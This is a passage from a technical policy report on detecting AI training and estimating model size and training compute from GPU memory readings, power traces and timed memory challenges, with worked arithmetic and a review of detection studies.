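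A regulator could ask developers to declare what they recalculate, but the answer may change during a run. *Fine-grained MoE Load Balancing with Linear Programming* (2025) notes that its training software can switch settings as it runs. When too many tokens go to the same experts, the software can recalculate the whole mixture-of-experts layer to avoid running out of memory, then go back to repeating only the experts' own calculations when the load evens out. Occupancy and operation counts could therefore shift from one step to the next because of the text being processed.

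## Telling training from serving by memory readings over time

A regulator who only wants to know whether a chip is training could look at the level of a reading, the ratio of operations to memory traffic, or how the readings change over seconds and minutes. The regulator doesn't have to work out what fills the chip's memory.

The amount of memory in use does little to distinguish training from serving. A busy server's weights and cache can fill as much memory as a training run, and some serving programs reserve nearly all of it at startup. Ratios and patterns in the memory readings are more promising, and researchers have tested both on real chips.

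### Operations per byte

Training mostly multiplies large matrices together, while decoding multiplies them by very thin ones and so does far fewer operations per byte moved. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) describes the thin multiplications as typically limited by memory bandwidth, but notes that they usually leave much of that bandwidth unused because each one moves so little data. A chip that decodes for a few users may therefore show only moderate memory activity, which makes its low number of operations per byte a better sign of decoding than its memory activity alone.

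Prompt reading can be hard to distinguish from training because it also multiplies large matrices. Rahman and Tajdari, who built the classifier that reads nine NVML counters, ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and compared their arithmetic intensity with that of a series of 32-bit training runs. Of the 286 configurations, 101 (35.3%) fell inside the training range.

| Work that was not training | Configurations | Intensity compared with training |
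|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, GPT-2 models | 115 | almost the same in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Classifying images, convolutional networks | 95 | enters the range as the batch grows |
| Decoding, GPT-2 models | 30 | memory-bound, because of the key-value cache |
| Classifying images, vision transformers | 19 | in the range even with one image at a time |
| Models with quantized weights | 18 | shifts with the number format |
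| Forward passes only, ResNet-50 | 9 | the closest relative of training |

The 35.3% is a share of the configurations that Rahman and Tajdari chose, so it doesn't predict how often a real server would look like a training run. The language models were also small by current standards, and few companies still serve models in 32-bit arithmetic. But Llama-3-70B, a larger model, also does more operations per byte than many training runs when it reads a long prompt. Some companies read prompts on one set of chips and decode on another, and their prompt-reading chips could have a training-like ratio all day.

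A low ratio is more informative. If a chip stays below 50 operations per byte for hours, it is very unlikely to be training a large model, because training at that ratio would waste most of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

### Patterns within a minute

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, gave an early sign of how much a minute of readings can reveal about a job. They released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from an MIT cluster of V100s and challenged other researchers to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was running. Each recording covers about 60 seconds and seven sensors: GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, power and two temperatures.

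Tang and colleagues' best method used how strongly each sensor varied and which sensors varied together. It identified the right network 93% of the time from a minute of readings in the middle of a job, but only 82% from the first minute. They suspect jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data.

All the labelled jobs were training, so the challenge did not test whether these readings can separate training from serving. When Tang and colleagues ranked the features in one of their other classifiers, the top three came from processor utilization and power, not memory.

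Rahman and Tajdari's study, from June 2026, is the most thorough test of whether training can be distinguished from serving by readings over time. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Once a second, they measured GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over PCIe.

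| Type of run | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | image classifiers, GPT-2, LoRA, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters split over several GPUs |
| Deliberately disguised training | 421 | |
| Serving | 352 | language models of up to 671 billion parameters, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other computing | 185 | physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle GPUs |

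They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 400), then classified each window as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others. Training made up 62% of the runs, so labeling every run "training" would have been right about 62% of the time.

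Even a false-positive rate of 3.1% could produce more false flags than true ones when most chips are serving. If a company had 10 chips training and 990 serving, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 10 in any one window, along with about 30 of the others, so about three out of four flags would be false. A regulator could wait for several flags in a row, which would help if the errors were random, but much less if they came from a few kinds of serving that always look like training.

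The classifier did well on GPU models it had no data from. Rahman and Tajdari left out each GPU model in turn, fitted the classifier to the other eight and tested it on ordinary runs on the missing one. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the models and at least 99.4% for the B200. A classifier fitted to a single consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-center chips, so variety in the data seems to matter. When Rahman and Tajdari left out an entire workload instead of a GPU model, an early version of the classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on ordinary runs.

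### What the memory readings contribute

At least 35 of the 166 features come from memory used or memory utilization. Many are plain statistics, such as the average and the highest value, but several describe change over time:

- The slope is the rate at which memory use rises or falls.
- The early change is the difference in memory use over the first 30 seconds, in absolute terms and as a percentage.
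- The time to plateau is how long memory use takes to level off.
- The correlation of power with memory is the extent to which the two rise and fall together.

Rahman and Tajdari don't explain in detail why these features work, but one reason may be how memory fills at the start of a training run. A PyTorch program loads the weights, stores activations during the first forward pass, adds gradients during the backward pass and creates Adam's running averages at the first update. PyTorch then keeps the memory it has reserved, so "memory used" climbs in stages and levels off. A vLLM server instead reserves nearly all its memory before it answers any requests.

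This difference would fade over a long training run. Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted less than three minutes on average, so startup made up a large part of many recordings. On the twentieth day of a pretraining run, "memory used" would probably be almost flat, as it is during serving. The correlation with power might remain useful if it uses memory utilization, which keeps changing with the work.

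The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari propose for actual use has two stages. One forest separates AI from other computing, using all the features, including peak memory use. A second forest separates training from serving. Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed from its data because a forest with access to them might learn how much memory particular models take up on particular GPUs. The second forest therefore has to rely on the shape of the readings, how regularly they repeat and how closely each reading resembles the ones shortly before it.

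Leaving levels out of one stage is a design choice and doesn't show that levels are useless. The 98.2% accuracy appears to come from a single forest with all 166 features, and the paper gives no separate accuracy for the stage without levels. Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows, which hold only five readings. That is too few to show much of a repeating pattern, so the 98.2% may depend more on levels than the two-stage design suggests.

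Rahman and Tajdari don't report how well a classifier does with memory readings alone, or how much accuracy falls without them. They mention an analysis of which features mattered most, but the chart they cite for it shows detection rates instead. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the evidence from each feature separately, reached 89.8% on the same data. The forest's advantage therefore comes largely from combinations of features, such as how much power varies while memory is rising. Memory readings may well be important in those combinations but not much use alone. The lack of a memory-only result is the most important gap in the evidence for a regulator considering a meter that records only occupancy and traffic.

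### What the classifier has not faced

The largest machine in the study had eight GPUs, and the largest model trained on it had 70 billion parameters. A frontier run uses thousands of chips connected by a network. Rahman and Tajdari expect such runs to be easy to recognize because the chips have to communicate so much. In their tests, training on several GPUs was easier to detect than training on one, and the detection rate was at least 99.6% for kinds of multi-GPU run left out of the classifier's data. They attribute this to NVLink, the link between GPUs in a server, but none of their nine signals measures NVLink traffic, so any effect must have shown up indirectly, perhaps in power or utilization.

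Their serving runs may be a greater weakness. They acknowledge that they did not test servers handling many users at once, which is how companies serve most commercial models. The training runs they list also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model spends long stretches generating text. Even if a classifier labeled every 30-second window of such a run correctly, the regulator would still have to decide whether a mixture of "training" and "serving" counts as training.

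Deliberate disguise lowers detection, in the worst case to 43% for a kind that the classifier had no examples of.

All these results depend on trustworthy counters. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those from a smart plug on one desktop computer, and for ordinary work the two rose and fell almost watt for watt. This shows that the sensor is accurate, but not that its owner would report the readings honestly. Rahman and Tajdari would want secure readings like those O'Gara and colleagues propose, along with proof that nobody has changed the monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that virtualization, which lets several customers share one GPU, hides low-level readings and can prevent a monitor from attributing the work to any one customer.

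### The optimizer update in the power supply

Some researchers measure the chip's electricity supply instead of reading its own counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and of 25 other kinds of work. A random forest separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. Like the second stage of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, it used only features that do not depend on the signal's absolute level.

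The most recognizable part of training was the optimizer update, which appeared as a short, deep dip in power. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit the update. The matrix units, which account for much of a busy chip's power, are nearly idle during the update's burst of HBM traffic, so power should fall while traffic rises.

The durations look plausible too. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model's states would take 224 gigabytes, far more than the H200's 141, so these runs probably used fewer bytes per parameter. If every model state were stored in 16 bits, the update would move about 14 bytes per parameter, or 196 gigabytes, which would take about 65 milliseconds at 3 terabytes a second. One complete step of Qwen3-14B, with two microbatches, lasted 1.24 seconds, so the dip would take up about a twentieth of the step.

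Gargiulo and Kulp also wrote a rule that detects such a dip. They set it so that it mislabeled none of their recordings of inference or other computing as training. On the training recordings where their classifier did worst, adding the rule raised the detection rate from 48–88% to at least 98%.

A pause in the work lowers both power and HBM traffic, while an update should lower power but raise traffic, so a monitor that reads both could tell the two apart. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training differ most at frequencies below 200 cycles a second, and following changes that fast takes at least one reading every 2.5 milliseconds. NVML counters read once a second would miss the update almost entirely. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Rahman and Tajdari recorded HBM traffic in bytes, so it is still an inference that the dip in power coincides with a burst of traffic.

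The update burst may also be a weaker signal in large runs. In Meta's 16,384-chip run of Llama 3 405B, each chip updated so few parameters that the burst would have lasted less than a millisecond. Communication gives large runs a different rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models each training step as a high-power phase of calculation followed by a low-power phase in which the chips exchange gradients. HBM traffic would probably also fall in the second phase, because the network delivers data far more slowly than HBM does.

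Kimpson and colleagues looked for this cycle in simulated power readings for a whole data center. Serving has no steady rhythm because requests join and leave the batch at every step. The length of a training step drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Their method tracks the changing frequency. It detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, as long as the meter took at least two readings a second.

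The simulated steps last between about 0.7 and 2 seconds. The usual compute formula gives about 6 seconds for a step of Llama 3 405B on Meta's cluster at 40% of peak speed, and a cycle that slow would be easier to follow with once-a-second readings. But a regular cycle doesn't prove training, and Kimpson and colleagues note that other workloads with a similar cycle also trigger their detector.

Unlike Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asks whether a chip is doing anything other than what its owner declared. The detector learns only from recordings of permitted work (here decoding, prompt reading and idling) and flags whatever looks different. On an H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median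 delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, of which only about half an hour was serving and the rest was idle time.

The model had only 168 million parameters, so these numbers are weak evidence about frontier work. Kimpson's experiments are more useful for showing how much a detector depends on the recordings of permitted work used to build it. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of those recordings, the detector flagged every window of prompt reading. With recordings from only a single day, it flagged 29% of decoding windows from other days.

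Kimpson then applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to the new recordings. One labelled 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows as training, and the other labelled all of them as training. Gargiulo and Kulp had fitted both classifiers to recordings from the same type of chip, but their inference recordings came from much larger models and contained only forward passes over whole texts, with no decoding. I would therefore treat 97% and 98.2% as results for particular collections of workloads, not as rates that a regulator could expect in someone else's data center.

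Kimpson's detector also flagged runs that performed every step of training but discarded the updates. A regulator could conclude from such an alarm that a chip did work resembling training, but would need a further inspection to find out whether any model changed.

### Checking the size of a served model

If a regulator has established that a chip is serving, byte counts can help check what it serves. Wave, the 2026 system that reads Nsight Compute's counters, tests claims that a model is at least or at most a certain size. To check a claimed minimum, it searches for a smaller model that would have produced the same counter values, and the claim stands if it finds none.

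The tests that sept-usc published with the code cover versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. In these tests, Wave should accept a claimed minimum size 25% below the model's true size and reject one 25% above it. Wave checks a decode step, not the reading of the prompt. The code also compares the bytes the chip actually loads to calculate attention's queries, keys and values with theoretical values. Measuring only that operation leaves out key-value cache traffic, which distorts estimates based on a whole step's traffic.

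Rahman and Tajdari instead describe Wave as a system that identifies families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy, so those percentages may not apply to the size checks. Nsight Compute slows a program too much for continuous monitoring, but a regulator could use a system like Wave for an occasional check on a single request.

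## Testing free memory with a timed challenge

Anyone with administrator control of a server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on its GPUs. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues propose a way to check memory without counters. A verifier, such as a regulator's inspector, fills most of a chip's HBM with random data and checks at unpredictable moments that the data is still there. As long as the data remains, the company can't use that memory for anything else.

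*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces this kind of test to Perito and Tsudik, who proposed in 2010 that a device could prove it had erased its memory by filling it with random data from the verifier and then calculating a result from that data. Jakobsson and Johansson, in *Retroactive Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms*, added timing, using a calculation that takes notably longer if malware is occupying some of a phone's memory. *SAGE* (2022) describes a timed test for GPUs, but it checks what code a GPU is running, not how much memory is free.

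### How a challenge works

1. The verifier sends a large block of random data, which the chip stores in HBM.
2. The verifier waits for a random time of up to two minutes, then sends some new random numbers, called nonces.
3. The chip uses the nonces and the stored block to calculate a hash, a short code that changes completely if any of its inputs change.
4. The verifier checks that the hash is correct and that it arrived on time. This requires a second copy of the block, or a way to regenerate it.

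The block has to be random because a program could compress data with any pattern into less space. The nonces stop the company from calculating the answers in advance and then deleting the block.

If the company has moved the block to host memory, the chip has to fetch it over the host link. The extra time is roughly

delay ≈ S / B

where S is the size of the block and B is the speed of the link. For a block of 60 gigabytes:

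| Where the block is | Speed | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|
| The H100's own HBM | 3,350 GB/s | 0.02 s |
| Host memory, over the GH200's internal link | 450 GB/s | 0.13 s |
| Host memory, over PCIe Gen5 | 64 GB/s | 0.94 s |
| Host memory, over PCIe Gen4, as measured | 26 GB/s | 2.3 s |

The hash must also read the block in an unpredictable order. If the order were predictable, a program could fetch the next piece from host memory while the chip was still hashing the last one, much as offloading systems fetch a model's next layer. If hashing a piece took longer than fetching the next, this would hide the delay completely. Monfared and colleagues use a hash function called Argon2id, in which the result of each step determines where the next step reads, so a program can't start fetching the next piece until the current step finishes.

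The challenges come at random times because a company that knew the schedule could use the memory between challenges and return the block about a second before each one. With waits of up to two minutes, a chip gets about one challenge a minute. If the block were missing a tenth of the time, each challenge would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and 50 challenges would have a 99.5% chance of revealing it at least once. Shorter absences take longer to catch. According to the sampling table in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catching a 1% violation rate with 95% probability takes 300 checks, or five hours at one a minute.

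### The test on an H100

Monfared and colleagues tried the method with a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, which left 20 gigabytes of HBM free. They took 550 measurements, comparing a block in HBM with one they had placed in host memory. The answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in host memory, and the two sets of times were easy to tell apart, even when the challenges ran remotely.

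If the gap was close to 350 milliseconds, it was smaller than the formula predicts for 60 gigabytes. At PCIe Gen5 speed, 350 milliseconds is enough time to transfer only about 22 gigabytes, so each challenge may have read only about a third of the block. The test would still be valid, because the company can't know which third the hash will read. But small violations would be harder to detect, since each missing gigabyte would add only about 6 milliseconds.

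They also ran challenges while the chip was serving language models of several sizes. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit in the remaining space, so part of the random block spilled into host memory and the answers became visibly slower. A 72-billion-parameter model takes 144 gigabytes in 16-bit form, more than the whole chip holds, so they presumably used a compressed version. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take 36 gigabytes, and at least 16 gigabytes of data would not fit on the chip.

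In that run, the model displaced the block. A company that wanted to pass the test would keep the block in place and put part of the model in host memory instead. The test would then detect nothing, but the model would run more slowly, which Monfared and colleagues regard as a built-in deterrent.

**False alarms.** The paper gives no false-positive or false-negative rates and doesn't set a time limit for passing. Choosing a limit is harder than the 350-millisecond gap suggests. A busy chip may answer slowly even with the whole block in place, because the hash shares memory bandwidth with the model. Reading 22 gigabytes takes about 8 milliseconds at the H100's best practical speed and 33 milliseconds at a quarter of that speed. About 4 missing gigabytes would add the same 25 milliseconds.

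The sample is also small for a system that would run constantly. Even if all 550 measurements were on the correct side of the limit, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.5%. A company with 10,000 chips would answer about 14 million challenges a day, so an error rate of 0.5% would produce about 70,000 false alarms a day. Repeating a challenge after a slow answer would remove many of these, unless a workload that always slows the chip down was the cause.

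All the competing workloads served models. Training creates and discards large activations within each step, so it might disturb the timing differently. Nobody appears to have measured this.

The challenges had a negligible effect on power use and tokens generated per second over ten minutes of continuous serving. Monfared and colleagues' other tests, which keep the chip's processors busy with puzzles, all used noticeably more power.

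The test burdens the company mainly by taking up three quarters of an H100's HBM. Llama-3-8B's weights take 16 gigabytes, which normally leaves 64 for the key-value cache, or about 490,000 tokens. With the block in place, 4 gigabytes remain, enough for about 30,000 tokens. A busy server could then handle far fewer requests at once, so it would produce far fewer tokens per second. The reported throughput probably doesn't include this loss, because it comes from workloads that were already running beside the tests.

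### What fits in the other 20 gigabytes

If a chip passes, at most 20 gigabytes of its HBM were free for other use at the moments tested. The company might be using that space for anything, or for nothing. A pass doesn't reveal how many parameters a model has or whether the chip is training it, but it does limit what could be there:

| Use | Bytes per parameter | Most parameters that fit in 20 GB |
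|---|---|---|
| Training with Adam, mixed precision | 16 | 1.25 billion |
| Training with Muon, mixed precision | 12 | 1.7 billion |
| Training with the leanest recipe | 4 | 5 billion |
| Serving, 16-bit weights | 2 | 10 billion |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 0.66 | 30 billion |
| Serving, 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 40 billion |

Activations or cache would reduce each of these figures. The figures also make the large assumption that the model stays entirely in one chip's HBM. Offloading systems such as Horizon-LM, which stream the model from host memory, can train far larger models in the same space, and serving software can use similar methods to run them. *Memory-Sovereign Inference* (2026) describes running models too large for the combined GPU and host memory allotted to them.

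Large clusters weaken the limit even more. If 1,024 chips each have 20 gigabytes free, together they have 20.5 terabytes, enough for the model states of 1.28 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each. The model states of Llama 3 405B took about 7 gigabytes per chip on Meta's larger cluster, so they would have fitted beside a 60-gigabyte block with about 13 gigabytes to spare. The activations took more than that, so Meta would have had to recalculate more of them or split them further, which would have slowed the run but probably not prevented it.

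To prevent a 400-billion-parameter model's states from fitting in the HBM of 1,024 chips, a regulator would have to leave less than 6.25 gigabytes free on each chip. With 16,384 chips, the limit would fall to less than 0.4 gigabytes, which is too little for most useful work. Reserving memory therefore restricts a single server much more than a frontier-scale cluster.

### Answers from another device

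A correct and punctual answer shows that some device has the block in fast memory, but not necessarily the device under test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, point out that a device can easily defeat such a test if another device calculates the answer for it. Earlier designs therefore assumed that the device had no outside contact during the test. Bursuc and colleagues proved that three protocols of their own remain secure even if the device has outside help, as long as communication with the helper is relatively slow.

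An H100 in a data center can exchange data with its neighbors over NVLink several times faster than with its host, so a neighbor could help it answer the challenge. Monfared and colleagues partly address this by tying the answer to small rounding differences between GPU models. That would expose an answer from a different kind of chip, but another H100 would produce the same rounding. They accept this limitation, but a regulator who cares about one particular chip couldn't. A regulator who cares about a whole cluster could challenge every chip at the same time, so that no chip has spare memory for another to use.

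Distance also limits what timing can reveal. Cankaya groups memory into "response-time domains", sets of locations that a verifier can't tell apart by how quickly they respond. Reading a server's own main memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, and fetching data from another server adds 1 to 2 microseconds. A probe beside the server should detect that extra delay, but according to Cankaya nobody has yet demonstrated a timing test over a network that distinguishes one server's memory from another's. The 350-millisecond gap is far easier to measure because it comes from moving gigabytes rather than from a single read.

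### Filling all of the memory

Offloading leaves a gap that a verifier could close by filling host memory and drives as well as HBM. The chip would then have no room for ordinary work, so this suits an occasional wipe better than continuous monitoring. A wipe would erase any undeclared model or half-finished training run stored on the machine, though any copy the company had already made elsewhere would survive.

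The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun testing this on H200s. As samdorey explains in *Memory Wipes*, sending the random data over a network would take two to three hours for a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage, so the machine generates the data itself from a short seed. It could then delete the data and regenerate any piece the verifier asked for. Amodo prevents this with a chain of calculations based on Bursuc and colleagues' work. Each stored value is a hash of several earlier values, and the machine keeps only values that take a long time to rebuild. The processor that fills main memory can calculate about 41,000 hashes in the millisecond allowed for an answer, but rebuilding a missing value takes at least 65,536.

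Building those chains is slow because most of the values are intermediate steps that the machine discards. Filling 130 gibibytes with one long chain would take 61 hours. Splitting the memory into many smaller chains is much faster, and Amodo estimates that filling all the HBM and main memory in a GB200 compute tray would take about 43 minutes. Drives take the longest to fill. A 1-terabyte drive slowed to an average of 160 mebibytes a second when Amodo filled it completely, so the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than a day. Amodo expects the wipe to miss less than 1 gibibyte per system, mainly the space the machine still needs for its operating system and drivers.

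### Leaving room only for permitted work

Reserving memory could also enforce a rule about what a company may run. If a regulator had approved a particular model for serving, it could fill all the memory that model doesn't need with random data. It could then test for the model's weights with the same kind of challenge, since Cankaya notes that a verifier can test for any data a company claims to have in memory. For Llama-3-8B on an H100, the random block would account for 60 gigabytes and the weights for 16, leaving 4 gigabytes unexplained instead of 20. Unless the model was public, as Llama is, the verifier would need a way to check answers about the weights without learning them.

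The December 2025 research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* works through the extreme case of proving that a chip is doing nothing. Random data fills almost all the memory, and the challenges come so close together that the chip has little time for anything but answering them. The scheme works in a simplified model with one processor and one memory, but a real server also has a CPU and a disk, which could store data or help with the answers. The author hasn't checked whether the scheme would work with an H100's actual speeds and considers part of it "fairly dicey". The note suggests basing the challenge on matrix multiplication, at which a GPU has a much larger advantage over a CPU. The author warns that the note probably contains major errors.

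New hardware could make these indirect tests unnecessary. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes placing a small open-source chip beneath each HBM stack to observe memory traffic directly and take snapshots of the contents. The chip would provide readings that a timed challenge can't, including the traffic patterns that might identify training. But this would work only in accelerators built with the chip. A timed challenge needs only software and a clock that the verifier trusts, so a regulator could use it on the H100s that companies already own.

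## From memory readings to an estimate of size and training compute

Suppose a company runs 2,048 H100s, and each has 60 gigabytes of HBM in use. Together the chips hold 123 terabytes, which at 16 bytes per parameter is enough to train a model with 7.7 trillion parameters. To get from this reading to the model's actual size, and then to the training compute that the law counts, a regulator has to make five assumptions:

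1. The bytes in use are model states.
2. The regulator knows how many bytes each parameter takes.
3. The regulator knows how many replicas the chips hold.
4. No part of the model is outside HBM.
5. The number of parameters determines the training compute.

All five can fail, but the errors they cause differ greatly in size.

### Testing the estimate on 2,048 chips

The estimate of 7.7 trillion parameters assumes that every byte holds model states. In Meta's largest run of Llama 3 405B, model states took up only about 7 of the roughly 43 gigabytes that each chip needed. If the same share applied here, the model states would take 19 terabytes, enough for 1.2 trillion parameters. The 60-gigabyte reading might not reflect the model at all, since JAX reserves that much on an H100 by default.

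The number of bytes per parameter has less effect on the estimate. Switching from Adam to Muon raises the estimate from 7.7 trillion to 10.2 trillion parameters, and the training recipe that uses the least memory, at 4 bytes per parameter, raises it to 30.7 trillion.

The number of replicas matters most:

| Replicas | Chips per replica | 16 bytes per parameter | 12 bytes | 4 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
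| 1 | 2,048 | 7.7 trillion | 10.2 trillion | 30.7 trillion |
| 8 | 256 | 960 billion | 1.3 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| 32 | 64 | 240 billion | 320 billion | 960 billion |
| 256 | 8 | 30 billion | 40 billion | 120 billion |
| 2,048 | 1 | 3.8 billion | 5 billion | 15 billion |

The largest figure is about 8,000 times the smallest. A regulator could narrow the range by assuming that the company trains the way other large developers do. Llama 3 405B, Kimi K2 and SK Telecom's two models used between 64 and 256 chips per replica. If the company does the same and trains with Adam or Muon in mixed precision, its model would have between 240 billion and 1.3 trillion parameters.

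Even that range depends on each replica keeping a full set of model states. In large runs, replicas usually divide the optimizer states among themselves, so the same memory can hold a larger model. With 16 replicas and ZeRO stage 1, the cluster stores 16 copies of the weights and gradients but only one set of optimizer states, or 76 bytes per parameter. The 123 terabytes would then fit 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with 480 billion if every replica kept a full set.

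Training Llama 3 405B could produce this reading. On 2,048 chips with Meta's layout, its model states would take about 9.5 gigabytes per chip, and activations and temporary data could fill the other 50. The original estimate of 7.7 trillion parameters would then be 19 times the model's actual size.

Offloading causes an error in the other direction. With eight chips per server, the cluster has 256 servers. If each has 1.5 terabytes of host memory, together they add 384 terabytes, about three times the HBM in use.

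### Why memory gives only an upper limit

Full memory doesn't prove that a model is large, because many other things can fill it. But a training run has to keep every parameter somewhere between steps, so memory does limit how large the model can be:

N ≤ (HBM in use + host memory) / k

where N is the number of parameters and k is the number of bytes per parameter in the training recipe. For the example cluster, the two kinds of memory total 507 terabytes, so a model trained at 16 bytes per parameter can have at most about 32 trillion parameters.

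That limit holds only under several conditions:

- The regulator has counted every machine that holds part of the model. If each server also had 28 terabytes of drive space, the limit would rise to about 480 trillion parameters.
- The value of k is no higher than the developer's true figure. If the developer might be using the 4-byte recipe, the regulator has to divide by 4.
- The readings come from the period when the run was in progress. A reading taken during a pause might miss a model that the company had saved elsewhere.
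- The readings are honest. Gargiulo and Kulp consider this the main weakness of on-chip counters, apart from their detection rate, because software under the operator's control reads them.

Instead of relying on the counters, the regulator can count the chips and calculate a limit from their installed memory capacity. The HBM of 2,048 H100s totals 164 terabytes, which gives a limit of 10.2 trillion parameters, excluding host memory. The occupancy reading lowered that limit by only a quarter, to 7.7 trillion. When host memory is included, the reading lowers the limit by only about 7%.

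A low reading would be more useful. If each chip had 5 gigabytes of memory in use and the regulator could rule out offloading, the model could have at most 640 billion parameters. But companies that spend heavily on a training run tend to fill their chips' memory.

The limit is also too high to be useful for the largest clusters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the HBM of 32,000 H100s could hold the training states of a 160-trillion-parameter model, 57 times the size of Kimi K3. A single server with eight H100s and 1.5 terabytes of host memory could hold the training states of at most about 134 billion parameters, unless it also uses its drives. An upper limit can support a small company's claim that it isn't training a trillion-parameter model, but it rules out little for a frontier developer.

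### Total and active parameters

The training compute of a mixture-of-experts model depends on the number of active parameters, so even a regulator who knew the exact number of parameters in memory would need to know how many are active to estimate compute.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. Each layer has eight experts, and the router picks two of them for each token. If s is the number of parameters that every token uses and e is the number in one expert across all the layers, then s + 8e = 47 billion and s + 2e = 13 billion, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters and about 1.7 billion are shared. To work this out, the regulator would need either the model's design or both the total and active counts, and occupancy gives at best the total count.

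The gap between total and active parameters varies a lot among open models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, trained from scratch on AMD chips. *EMO* (2026) describes one with 14 billion total and 1 billion active, which uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B.

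| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 3.6 |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 9.2 |
| EMO | 14 billion | 1 billion | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |

The ratio is the factor by which the regulator would overestimate compute per token. It doesn't rise consistently with size, since EMO, the smallest model in the table, has the second-highest ratio. A correction based on typical models could therefore be off by several times. If the example cluster held a 480-billion-parameter model, its active parameters could number anywhere from 26 billion to 133 billion, based on the ratios in the table.

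### From parameters to training compute

Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which memory doesn't reveal. Developers choose very different amounts of text for models of similar size. The models in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, following a 2022 recommendation for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter and EMO on about 1,000.

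Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or nearly 11,000 per active parameter. Its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations by the 6 × N × D formula. A regulator who knew the exact number of active parameters but assumed 20 tokens for each would estimate 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, about 550 times too low. Training a small model for so long can make commercial sense because small models are cheaper to serve.

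Assuming a fixed number of tokens per parameter also magnifies the effect of any error in the size estimate, because a model twice as large would train on twice as many tokens and need four times the compute. At 16 bytes per parameter, the example cluster could hold a model with anywhere from 3.8 billion to 7.7 trillion parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter and at 40% of peak speed, the cluster would need about 35 minutes to train the smallest model and 277 years to train the largest.

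The regulator can estimate compute much more easily from the number of chips and how long they run, which requires no memory readings. At 40% of peak speed, 2,048 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. They would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ after 143 days and the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ after almost four years. The main uncertainties are how busy the chips were and how much of their work was training.

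### Adding memory to an operation count

If the regulator has an independent count of operations, a size estimate can turn it into an estimate of training tokens:

D = C / (6 × N)

where C is the operation count and N is the number of active parameters. The regulator can compare the result with the developer's declaration.

Suppose the chips in the example perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations during a run. The company declares that it trained a dense model on 1 trillion tokens, using Adam in mixed precision and 16 replicas that each kept a full set of model states. For the declaration to match the operation count, the model must have 1 trillion parameters. But 16 replicas of that size would need 256 terabytes, more than twice the memory in use. If the regulator has ruled out offloading, something in the declaration must be wrong.

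The 123 terabytes could hold at most 480 billion parameters in that layout. Training a model of that size on 1 trillion tokens takes 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ with full activation recomputation. At least 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations remain unexplained. They may have come from failed runs, smaller experiments or serving, or the company may have trained the model on more text than it declared.

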